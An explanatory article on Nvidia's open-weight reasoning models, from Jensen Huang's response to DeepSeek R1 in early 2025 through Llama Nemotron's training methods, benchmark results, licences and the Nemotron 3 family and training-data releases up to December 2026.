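# Nvidia's open-weight reasoning models since 2025: Llama Nemotron and its successors

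## DeepSeek R1 and Jensen Huang's response, January to March 2025

Llama Nemotron is a family of language models that the American chip company Nvidia released in March 2025. They were the first reasoning models with the Nemotron name, and anyone could download them. Nvidia later released more Nemotron models and large collections of training data, and by December 2026 it was presenting itself as an American champion of open models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable reasoning model, and Nvidia lost about $593 billion of market value in a single day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by praising R1 and arguing that investors had misread it.

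A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Answering a hard question can take thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token requires some computing. Engineers use the term "inference" for running a finished model and "training" for making it.

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what it writes. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it or train it further. Full open source also requires publishing the training data and code, so that an outsider could in principle rebuild the model and see what went into it. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its methods, but not the training data. Huang and most of the press still called R1 "open source".

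### Nvidia's business and its earlier models

Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models train and run, along with networking and complete systems built around them. For the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the share-price fall, NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $39.3 billion. Models are a sideline, as Bryan Catanzaro, one of the vice-presidents in charge of Nemotron, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026: "the model is not the thing that runs our business, it's the systems."

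Nvidia was already publishing model weights as a sideline, and retraining Meta's Llama models, before DeepSeek was widely known outside the field, though none of these early releases was a reasoning model. The timeline that Interconnects published with the interview begins the Nemotron name in November 2023 with Nemotron-3 8B, a set of eight-billion-parameter models for business customers. The much larger Nemotron-4 340B came in June 2024, and with it Nvidia described how it generated synthetic training data. In October 2024 Nvidia released Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which it made by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B.

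Nemotron-3 8B is not part of the Nemotron 3 family, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and whose smallest model has 31.6 billion parameters. Nvidia later reused the number 4 as well, so the names "Nemotron 3" and "Nemotron 4" are ambiguous without a date.

### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a conventional language model from the previous month. DeepSeek's figure for the number of chips used to train V3 alarmed the market. According to Quartz, the company said it had used a cluster of just under 2,050 H800s, a reduced-capability Nvidia chip, while American firms were using tens of thousands of more advanced chips for models of similar size. DeepSeek's models nevertheless performed about as well as those of OpenAI and Meta.

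Nvidia's share price depended on investors expecting that better models would need ever more of its best chips. If a Chinese start-up could match the leading AI developers with about two thousand weaker chips, those developers had perhaps been buying more than they needed and might now buy fewer. On 27 January the shares fell 17%. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang has some strong words for DeepSeek* puts the loss at $593 billion, and Dyos (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called GTC a Super Bowl*, puts it at $589 billion. By either figure, no American company had ever lost so much in a day.

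That conclusion did not account for the chips needed to serve the finished model to millions of people. The size of the training cluster does not show how many that will take, and a reasoning model needs an unusually large amount of computing to serve. Nvidia made this point almost at once in a written statement in January: "Inference requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs and high-performance networking" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). The company also named three "scaling laws", or ways in which more computing yields a better model: pretraining (the initial training), post-training (the further training that follows), and "test-time scaling" (letting the model write more before it answers).

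### What Huang said, in order

Huang himself kept quiet in public until 20 February, when DataDirect Networks, a storage company and Nvidia partner, released a pre-recorded interview between him and its own chief executive, Alex Bouzari. It was a friendly setting. The market, Huang said, had reacted to R1 as if to say "Oh my gosh, AI is finished", when in his view "It's exactly the opposite." He blamed a mental picture in which "the world was pretraining and then inference", with all the heavy computing at the start and little afterwards. "Obviously, that paradigm is wrong," he said, since teaching a model to reason takes a great deal of computing after pretraining. He was warm about R1, calling it "the world's first reasoning model that's open-source" and the excitement around it "incredible". ("First" was generous: Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview,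 in November 2024.)

Nvidia reported its quarterly results on 26 February. At the end of the call with analysts, Huang called R1 "an excellent innovation" and said that, more importantly, DeepSeek had "open-sourced" a world-class reasoning model. He said nearly every AI developer was now applying R1 or techniques like it. McKenna (2025), in *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings*, reports that Nvidia had sold $11 billion worth of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips, in the quarter, and that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still planning to spend as much as $320 billion on AI and data centres.

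The same day, Huang told CNBC in an interview carried by NBC DFW that the computation needed for reasoning is "100 times more than what we used to do".

Huang gave his fullest response on 18 March, in his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose. He said the computing that AI now needed was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year". He appeared on CNBC again the next day, and NBC Miami quotes him as saying, "This reasoning AI consumes 100 times more compute than a non-reasoning AI."

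Huang used the same factor of a hundred for three different comparisons. In February he compared reasoning with the computing of the past, in the keynote he compared the industry's needs with a forecast made a year earlier, and on 19 March he compared one kind of model with another. A forecast can be wrong by a factor of a hundred for many reasons, including more users, even if no single answer takes a hundred times as much computing.

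### Where the hundred comes from

Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, a transcript of the speech, shows how Huang arrived at a hundredfold increase in computation. A reasoning model breaks a problem into steps, may try several approaches, and checks its own answer. Each step goes back into the model as input for the next, so the model generates more tokens, ten times as many by Huang's estimate. To keep users from waiting ten times as long for a reply, the hardware must also produce tokens ten times faster. Multiplying the two increases gives the hundredfold figure.

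Nvidia showed a video of R1 and Meta's conventional model, Llama 3, planning the seating at a wedding table. The plan had to respect traditions and photogenic angles and keep feuding relatives apart. Llama 3 answered in 439 tokens and got the seating wrong, and Huang called these "wasted tokens." R1 wrote about 8,600 tokens and got it right.

The demonstration supports Huang's claim that reasoning takes more tokens. The ratio was about 20 to 1, higher than the 10 to 1 he had assumed, but it comes from a single prompt chosen by Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips. The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis cites Nvidia figures in which a reasoning model uses 20 times the tokens and 150 times the computing, so each of its tokens requires seven or eight times as much computing as a conventional model's. Huang said R1 needed the extra computing because it is the more complex model, with 680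 billion parameters.

That step is doubtful. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, in this case about 37 billion parameters. If the Llama in the video was the common 70-billion-parameter version, which uses all of its parameters for every token, R1 did less arithmetic per token than Llama did. R1 does need a bigger machine, because the chips have to hold all 680 billion parameters in memory, but that doesn't mean it needs 150 times the computation.

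The tenfold speed has a similar problem. Producing ten times the tokens in the same time takes ten times the computing, so multiplying by ten again for speed counts the same work twice. Huang made a better argument later in the speech. A data centre is most productive when it processes many users' requests in one large batch, but large batches make each user wait. By his figures, one megawatt of Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, could produce about 2.5 million tokens per second if users could wait, but only about 100,000 if each user was to get 100 tokens per second. Faster answers can therefore require more hardware, up to 25 times as much in that example. A hundredfold rise in the hardware needed for a fast reasoning answer is conceivable, but Huang did not show that it was typical.

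Lockwood (2025), an infrastructure engineer who attended the keynote, writes in *GTC 2025 recap* that the two tenfold factors "are completely made up, of course" and that the pitch was aimed at investors rather than engineers. That seems right about the number 100, but it would be too harsh on the broader argument that reasoning needs much more computing, since reasoning models do write far more tokens and also need a lot of computing to train. Huang described training in which a model attempts each of millions of problems with known answers hundreds of times, uses tens of thousands of tokens per attempt, and is rewarded when it does well. Even one million problems, with a hundred attempts each and ten thousand tokens per attempt, would require a trillion tokens.

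### Does cheaper reasoning mean more chips?

Even if Huang was right about how much computing an answer takes, it would not follow that the world needs more chips. Total computing is the number of answers people ask for multiplied by the computing each one takes. DeepSeek had frightened investors by showing that the computing needed for a given answer could drop sharply. If it drops to a quarter, total computing rises only if people ask for more than four times as many answers. Huang's conclusion therefore depends on usage growing faster than the computing per answer falls, and he offered a forecast of this but no data.

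Economists call the optimistic case Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. SemiAnalysis applied it to AI in March 2025, arguing that the cost of running current models limits their use, so total consumption rises as that cost drops. Critics had compared falling token prices with the fibre-optic bubble of the late 1990s, and SemiAnalysis responded by asserting that demand for bandwidth has limits while demand for intelligence "grows to infinity". The fibre bubble also offers suppliers little reassurance, because many of the companies that had laid the cable went bankrupt even though internet traffic grew enormously.

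At GTC, Nvidia also launched Dynamo, free software that divides the work of inference among GPUs. Dyos reports that Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, said it could deliver "30 times more performance in the same number of GPUs" for reasoning models like DeepSeek's. Taken at face value, that gain would more than offset the twentyfold rise in tokens in the wedding-table example, and Nvidia would sell no extra chips unless people asked more questions. Huang acknowledged the problem when he showed how many fewer racks a Blackwell data centre would need and imagined his own sales staff protesting, "Jensen, you're selling them less."

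The real efficiency gains were probably smaller. Lockwood reads the keynote's charts as showing 9.2 million tokens per second per megawatt for Blackwell and 2 million for Hopper, which is less than a fivefold gain. If so, generating twenty times as many tokens would take more than four times as much power even with no new users, which makes Huang's argument about demand much stronger.

Anyone who sold in January 2025 because they expected demand for chips to shrink was wrong, and Huang was right. NVIDIA (2025) reported data centre revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter to October 2025. NVIDIA (2026) reported $89.0 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and the figure for the quarter to October 2026 was $107.6 billion, according to NVIDIA.

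It is harder to say whether he was right for the reason he gave. Data centre revenue was already growing by 93% a year in the quarter that ended as R1 came out. That rate had slowed to 66% by the quarter to October 2025 and did not pass 100% until 2026, so any extra demand from R1 did not appear as faster growth in 2025. But sales are a poor measure of demand when a company cannot make enough chips, and Huang said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out". He has also offered a different explanation for the growth, saying with the July 2026 results that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that several leading labs were now expanding at once. Nvidia does not split its data centre revenue between training and inference in these results, so it is unclear from them how much of the growth came from people asking reasoning models more questions.

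### Praise and interest

Huang's praise of R1's openness was justified, whatever he stood to gain from it. DeepSeek published the model's weights, and developers adopted them, including Nvidia, which used R1's output to train its own reasoning models.

But Huang stood to gain a good deal. Anyone who downloads a model with 680 billion parameters needs somewhere to run it, and in early 2025 that usually meant Nvidia's chips. When he praised R1 as a gift to every developer, three weeks after Nvidia's worst day on the stock market, he was also describing many new customers. Catanzaro openly acknowledged this general interest in Interconnects, describing an opportunity for Nvidia "to grow our market whenever AI grows". Huang's praise may still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence that he values openness for its own sake, because a chip seller who didn't would have said much the same.

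Near the end of the GTC keynote, Huang returned to the two models he had compared on a wedding seating problem. He said R1 was obviously much smarter than Llama 3, "but we can do it even better than that", and announced an Nvidia reasoning model that any company could download and run on its own machines.

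## How Llama Nemotron was built and how it performed, March to May 2025

Llama Nemotron, the reasoning model that Huang announced at GTC, came in three sizes. Nano has 8 billion parameters and can run on a PC, Super has 49 billion and runs on a single data-centre GPU, and Ultra has 253 billion and needs a server with several GPUs. In its announcement of 18 March, NVIDIA (2025) said that its training had made the models up to 20% more accurate than the models they were based on, and that they ran five times as fast as other leading open reasoning models. It aimed them at companies that build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nano and Super were available the same day, and Ultra followed on 7 April.

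All three are modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. In the announcement, Nvidia credited the training data to its own Nemotron models and unnamed "other open models". *Llama-Nemotron*, the technical report Nvidia published in May (Bercovich, Levy, Golan and colleagues, 2025), names these other models, the most important of which were DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models.

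The technical report divides the work into five stages. Nvidia cut the Llama model down so that it would run faster, then trained it to recover what it had lost. Next, it used imitation to teach the model to reason and reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. Finally, it trained the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Nano skipped the first two stages, and only Ultra went through reinforcement learning for reasoning.

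### Cutting Llama down

Llama is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets the model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and the feed-forward part processes each token by itself. Attention requires a cache, a record of every earlier token. The cache fills more of the chip's memory as the text grows, which is a serious problem for a model that writes thousands of tokens per answer.

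Some layers can lose part of these components with little harm to the answers, and Nvidia finds them with a method called Puzzle. For every layer, it makes a set of substitutes that need less computation, some with no attention and others with a narrower feed-forward part, down to 10% of the original width. It trains each substitute to produce the same output as the original layer from the same input. This is a small-scale form of distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The substitutes don't depend on one another, so Nvidia can train them all at once.

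Puzzle then chooses one version of each layer. There are far too many combinations to test, since even ten versions of each of 100 layers would give 10<sup>100</sup>. Puzzle therefore scores every substitute layer for quality and for the memory and time it needs. An integer-programming solver, a standard kind of software for choosing whole items under fixed limits, searches for the best set of layers that meets the memory and speed requirements.

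Ultra went through a further step called FFN Fusion. In places, Puzzle had removed attention from several layers in a row, leaving a run of feed-forward networks that the chips had to compute one after another. Nvidia replaced each run with fewer, wider networks that the chips can compute in parallel. Ultra responded 1.71 times as fast as Llama 405B, against a target of 1.5.

Nvidia had trained each substitute to fit the original network, not the other substitutes, so the assembled models needed further training. Super trained on 40 billion tokens of distillation data, and Ultra trained on 65 billion, followed by 88 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text. These were small amounts compared with the roughly 15 trillion tokens on which Meta had trained Llama 3.1, according to Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*. Ultra had over a third fewer parameters than its parent, Llama 405B, but it was better at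 mathematics and scored 88.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with the parent's 88.6.

Bercovich and colleagues measured Super's advertised fivefold speed advantage over Llama 3.3 70B with each model on a single H100, a Hopper-generation chip with 80 GB of memory. At one byte per parameter, Llama's weights take up 70 GB and leave 10 GB for all users' caches combined, while Super's leave 31 GB. When Llama ran on four chips, its best configuration, Super's advantage dropped to about 2.2 times.

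Nvidia also chose Ultra's size to fit the memory of a standard server, which has eight H100s with 640 GB in total. At one byte per parameter, Ultra needs 253 GB, which leaves plenty of room for caches. R1 has 671 billion parameters (Huang had rounded up to 680), so its weights alone need 671 GB and do not fit. To compare the two models, Nvidia had to run R1 on eight H200s, which have more memory. In a developer post, NVIDIA (2025) reported that Ultra's throughput, the total number of tokens it produces per second for all users, was up to four times R1's.

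That advantage may not hold in large data centres. On one server, fitting the model into memory matters most, but a large data centre can spread R1 over many servers. R1 could well be cheaper to run there, because it uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Ultra uses all 253 billion of its own, about seven times as many.

### Learning to reason from R1

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. For the reasoning examples, R1 wrote the responses, including reasoning traces, the text of its intermediate steps. The student model learns to predict each next token in R1's responses.

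For mathematics, Nvidia collected problems from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website popular with students who enter maths competitions. A Qwen model extracted the problems and their final answers from the discussions. Nvidia discarded proofs, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions, since a program can't easily check a proof and a model can guess the others. R1 then attempted each problem 16 times, and Nvidia kept the solutions that reached the expected answer. If the forum gave no clear answer, Nvidia used the most common answer among the attempts as the expected one, so a mistake the models made consistently could be accepted as correct.

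R1 also wrote solutions to 28,904 competitive programming questions. Bercovich and colleagues describe checking that the code was valid Python, but not testing whether it solved the problem. Even so, results improved as they increased the number of coding samples from 25,000 to 736,000, and had not levelled off at that point. For the science data, Qwen models wrote many of the questions and R1 answered them.

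The dataset grew to 33.0 million samples, of which about 3.9 million (12%) contain reasoning. Most of the rest are ordinary maths solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that attempted every problem 64 times. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* breaks down an earlier version by source. Qwen models wrote 29.3 million of that version's roughly 31.0 million samples, and R1 wrote only 1.2 million.

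Counting samples understates R1's contribution, because a reasoning trace is much longer than an ordinary answer. If traces were ten times as long on average, that 12% of the samples would make up more than half of the text. It is also unclear whether each model was trained on the data in these proportions. According to the developer post, Super's fine-tuning used 4 million of the 30 million samples, while Bercovich and colleagues write that it used the full dataset.

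The ordinary answers also helped teach the models when not to reason. Long reasoning is wasteful for a simple request, so users can write "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off" in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. To teach this switch, Nvidia took prompts from the reasoning data and had Llama-based models answer each one directly. It then trained on both responses, with the reasoning response labelled "on" and the direct answer labelled "off". Since the question is the same in both cases, the model can only use the label to tell which kind of response to give.

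Turning reasoning on helps much more on some tests than on others. Ultra scored 72.5 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with reasoning on and 16.7 with it off. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it scored about 89 either way.

### Improving on the teacher

After fine-tuning, Ultra was still worse than R1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 66.4 and R1 scored 71.5.

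Imitation training does not reward a student model for outperforming its teacher. It measures how closely the student predicts R1's text, so a better solution counts as an error wherever its wording differs from R1's. Removing R1's wrong answers helps, because the student then learns only from the correct ones, but it cannot add solutions that R1 never found. Bercovich and colleagues write that distillation "inherently sets an upper bound" on the student. "Inherently" may be too strong, given that filtering, but Ultra was behind R1 at this point on all five of the maths, science and coding tests for which they give both scores.

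Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training Huang had described in his keynote, doesn't use a teacher's responses. Nvidia used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. In every round, Ultra answered 72 questions 16 times each. A Llama model compared each final answer with the correct one. Ultra was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place, or leaving it out when the switch was off.

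GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them.

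The questions therefore had to be hard enough. Nvidia had Super attempt each one eight times and threw out any it got right six or more times. Nvidia then trained on the easier remaining questions before the harder ones, which gave steadier training and higher accuracy than a random order.

This stage took about 140,000 H100 hours, or about ten days on the 576 chips Nvidia used. Meta had used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, roughly 220 times as many. Nvidia's figure excludes the other stages and any failed experiments, but Meta clearly did most of the computing behind Ultra.

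Ultra finished with 76.0 on GPQA-Diamond, 4.5 points above R1. The test has only 198 questions, so the lead amounts to about nine of them. Nvidia also chose which saved versions of its models to keep partly by their scores on reasoning benchmarks, which tends to inflate the final scores. It started reinforcement learning from an earlier fine-tuned version of Ultra that scored lower than some others, because too much fine-tuning made reinforcement learning less likely to succeed. The score of 66.4 before reinforcement learning may therefore understate what fine-tuning alone could have achieved. Even so, it is hard to attribute a gain of almost ten points to these choices.

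Nano and Super did not get this training. In Nvidia's early experiments, reinforcement learning improved smaller models less than imitation did, and computing power was limited.

Fine-tuning on reasoning had made Super worse at following instructions, so the last stage of training began with a short run of reinforcement learning for Super and Ultra, in which a program checked whether each response obeyed the prompt's instructions. Nvidia then trained all three models to give answers people prefer, using a separate model to predict those preferences. This raised Super's score on Arena Hard, a test of chat quality, from 69.1 to 88.1. The goals of following instructions and matching people's preferences partly conflicted, so Nvidia merged several versions of Super to get a compromise.

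### How good the models were

Bercovich and colleagues report these scores for Ultra and R1, with reasoning on:

| Test | Ultra after imitation | Finished Ultra | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
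| IFEval (instructions) | 83.2 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Arena Hard (chat) | not given | 87.0 | 92.0 |

Ultra led in science and R1 led in chat, but the two were about level elsewhere. AIME25 has 30 problems, so Ultra's lead there was less than one problem. Matching R1 eleven weeks after its release, with a model that fits on a smaller server, was still an achievement.

Super's results were more mixed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a smaller model, beat it by 79.5 to 67.5 on AIME24 and by 63.4 to 45.5 on LiveCodeBench, though Super was well ahead on GPQA-Diamond. Bercovich and colleagues call LiveCodeBench the only area where Super underperforms, and attribute this to its being trained on an earlier version of the data. Their AIME24 results contradict the claim that it was the only one, since Super scored below both QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

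Nano is the best evidence for the quality of Nvidia's data. DeepSeek had distilled R1 into a Llama of the same size, and Nano beat that model by 61.3 to 50.4 on AIME24 and by 54.1 to 49.0 on GPQA-Diamond. The two models had nearly the same base and main teacher, so the difference probably comes from Nvidia's data and training.

Outside measurements of Ultra are somewhat lower than Nvidia's. Design for Online's *NVIDIA*, a page that reprints results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, lists scores of 72.8 on GPQA-Diamond and 63.7 on AIME 2025. These scores make Ultra's lead over R1 look less secure, but they don't show that Ultra was worse, because testers use different prompts and settings.

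Nvidia claimed that Ultra was the most "intelligent" open model as of April 2025, based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which then combined seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models on 28 April, three weeks after Ultra and a few days before Nvidia published the technical report. On a later version of the index, the largest original Qwen3 model scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Ultra scores 15, according to figures reprinted by Design for Online. If Qwen3 also scored higher than Ultra on the version used at the time, Ultra led for about three weeks.

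On the later version of Artificial Analysis's index, Ultra may never have led the open-weight models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) named DeepSeek V3 0324, a conventional model from March 2025, as the top open-weight model of a year earlier, with a score of 22. Ultra also did poorly on some of the newer tests. Nvidia had promoted it for building agents, but it completed only 2.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests agents at a computer's command line. It is a little unfair to judge Nvidia's claim by these tests, since they came later. By August 2025, Artificial Analysis was calling OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent American open-weight model, though it ranked behind updated versions of R1 and Qwen3 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

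### What Nvidia released, and on what terms

Nvidia published the weights of all three models, along with a version of Ultra from before fine-tuning. It also published its training software and post-training data. Bercovich and colleagues call the dataset complete, but the developer post says Nvidia released "a large portion" of the data. Either way, Nvidia released more than DeepSeek had with R1, whose training data remained private.

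Nvidia's own licence allows commercial use and modified versions, and Nvidia claims no ownership of what the models write. Users lose their rights if they sue anyone claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent, a condition already in the June 2024 version (NVIDIA, 2024). The version of 28 April 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) also ends the rights of anyone who bypasses or weakens a safety guardrail in the model, which could arguably include a developer who retrains Ultra to refuse fewer requests. In October 2025, Nvidia relaxed this rule to let users replace a guardrail with a similar one (NVIDIA, 2025). In Ultra's documentation, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1*, Nvidia warns of the model's "weakness to alignment-breaking attacks" and advises users to add separate protective software.

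The models were also subject to Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama to display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama". This is why the family is called Llama Nemotron. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need Meta's permission, and Meta forbids some uses, including military ones. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) found that Meta had dropped the earlier licence's ban on using Llama's output to improve other companies' language models. Under that ban, nobody could have used the Llama-written answers in Nvidia's dataset to train a model outside the Llama family.

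Alibaba's terms had a smaller effect. A Qwen licence reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB requires developers to acknowledge Qwen if they distribute a model trained on its output. That is probably why Ultra's documentation includes the sentence "This model was improved with Qwen."

Nvidia also sells a package, called a NIM, that combines the model with software for running it efficiently. Companies can pay for this software, which has a separate proprietary licence, or run the free weights with other tools.

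Meta did not release Llama's training data. It says only that it trained Llama 3.1 on publicly available sources, and the European Open Source AI Index found no documentation of what those sources were. An outsider could repeat much of the fine-tuning with Nvidia's data and software, but would have to start from Llama, as Nvidia did, and only Meta could rebuild that model.

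## Nvidia's own models and open training data, mid-2025 to December 2026

Nvidia was working on a replacement for Llama before it had finished releasing Llama Nemotron. On 19 March 2025, the day after Huang announced that family, the company released Nemotron-H, a research model it had designed and trained in-house. Nvidia's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet last updated in August 2026, dates the "clean break" with Llama to 18 August 2025. That day Nvidia released Nemotron Nano 2, a nine-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

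Training from scratch let Nvidia choose the design, the data and the licence, but it also had to pay for the pretraining that Meta had previously done. According to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained its next small model on 25 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion for Llama 3.1.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 2 | 18 August 2025 | 9 billion | 9 billion |
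| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15 December 2025 | 31.6 billion | about 3.2 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11 August 2026 | 31.6 billion | about 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 15 October 2026 | 74 billion | 9 billion |

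The 3.5 models are updates to the Nemotron 3 generation. Lightning has the same number of parameters as Nemotron 3 Nano, and Nvidia sells it as a fast model for the routine steps of an agent's work. Super VL can also read images, documents and video. According to *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026), Bolt stores each parameter in two bits. Its 74 billion parameters therefore take up about 18.5 GB, so the model fits on a 24 GB graphics card.

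On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick decisions for agents, and Nemotron 4 Super, due in early 2027. The company says Nemotron 4 Super will have a new architecture and generate tokens five times as fast, but outsiders can't check these claims until the model is released.

### Why long reasoning costs less

Llama is a transformer, so its attention layers use every earlier token to compute the next one and need more computation as the text grows. At the 100,000th token of a reasoning trace, they process about 100 times as many earlier tokens as at the 1,000th.

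A Mamba layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each token, so the hundred-thousandth token takes no more computation or memory to process than the first. But the summary loses detail, and models made only of Mamba layers are weak at retrieving one exact fact from a long text. Nvidia therefore keeps attention in selected layers, which makes the model a hybrid.

The dimensions in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest model's technical report, show how much memory this saves. Each of Ultra's attention layers caches 512 numbers per token, while a Mamba layer's summary takes about 2.1 million numbers however long the text is. The attention layer therefore needs less memory for texts under 4,096 tokens and more for longer ones, so the hybrid design saves memory on long reasoning and long documents but not on short chats. At a million tokens, the most Ultra accepts,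 the attention layer's cache is about 250 times as large as the Mamba layer's summary.

Nemotron 3 added mixture-of-experts layers to the hybrid. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, each of these layers has 512 experts, which are small feed-forward networks, and a router picks 22 of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters per token, while Llama Nemotron Ultra used all 253 billion of its parameters. Each parameter in use takes roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so Nemotron 3 Ultra does about a fifth of the arithmetic per token despite being more than twice as large.

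All 550 billion of Ultra's parameters still have to fit in memory, so Nvidia stored most of them in NVFP4, a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they take about 275 GB, so Ultra can run on a server with eight H100s, like its predecessor. Nvidia trained Super and Ultra in this format from the start so that they would learn to be accurate within it. A small extra network also drafts several tokens ahead, and Ultra checks them all at once, which is faster than generating one token at a time.

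In Nvidia's tests with 8,000 input tokens and 64,000 output tokens, Ultra had 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5. All three are Chinese open-weight models with fewer active parameters than Ultra, so the number of active parameters can't explain its advantage. The hybrid layers are a likely cause. Software may be another, because Nvidia ran Ultra on its own TensorRT-LLM and the other models on vLLM, a general-purpose open-source program.

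### Which training data Nvidia released

With Llama Nemotron, Nvidia could publish only the data from its own later training, since Meta had kept Llama's pretraining data private. Once Nvidia trained its own models, it could release much more. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper introducing the family, Nvidia promised over 10 trillion tokens of data. NVIDIA (2025) reported three trillion new tokens in its launch announcement. With Ultra, Nvidia added 10 million fine-tuning samples and a million reinforcement-learning tasks.

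By its own count, Nvidia had published more than 10 trillion pretraining tokens, about 50 million post-training samples and about 2 million reinforcement-learning tasks by August 2026. It had also published 55 reinforcement-learning environments, which are programs that set a task and check what the model does. The environments may be the most useful part for other developers, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

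NVIDIA (2026) lists 14.8 trillion tokens of training data from 226 datasets in Ultra's model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights. The public collections listed there as the base of the pretraining data add up to about 12.0 trillion tokens, or four-fifths of the total. Most of this is text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nvidia filtered the text and used other models to rewrite or translate some of it.

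Nvidia did not release some data it had bought or licensed, including translations from the language-data company TAUS and coding problems from HackerRank. It also withheld several of its own datasets, including some for long documents and software repair. In the model card, Nvidia describes the release as "major portions" of the data in one place and, less accurately, as "our final pre-training and post-training data" in another.

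Publishing pretraining data is legally riskier than publishing weights. Web pages are mostly under copyright, and American law treats copying a work and distributing copies as separate rights. A court could accept training on web pages as fair use and still rule against a company for distributing them. A public dataset also lets authors search for their own work, which they can't easily do with a model's parameters. Common Crawl already distributes much of the same text, which probably makes Nvidia's release less risky but doesn't give Nvidia the authors' permission.

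Nvidia's terms pass much of this risk to the user. To download the main pretraining datasets, a developer must ask for access and accept an agreement that grants no rights to copyrighted material in them. According to Nvidia's summary of the agreement, the developer may use the data only to train its own AI systems and may not share it. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the developer has 14 days to delete every copy. Read literally, these terms forbid a researcher from downloading the data just to study it, which undercuts one of the main reasons for publishing it. Most of the post-training data has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and share it with credit.

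### The models that wrote the data

Nvidia continued to rely on other companies' models after it stopped basing its own on Llama. R1 had generated reasoning traces for Llama Nemotron, and newer Chinese models generated much of Ultra's fine-tuning data. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 370,000 conversations by working through command-line tasks. DeepSeek models also generated 3.7 million maths solutions, and Zhipu's GLM-5 generated the chat examples. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the main teacher model for competitive programming, with 3.5 million traces.

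Nvidia also used other companies' models to prepare pretraining data. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B translated 390 billion tokens of web text, and Microsoft's phi-4 rewrote code and mathematics from Common Crawl. Nvidia also lists some data from closed American models, including GPT-5.5.

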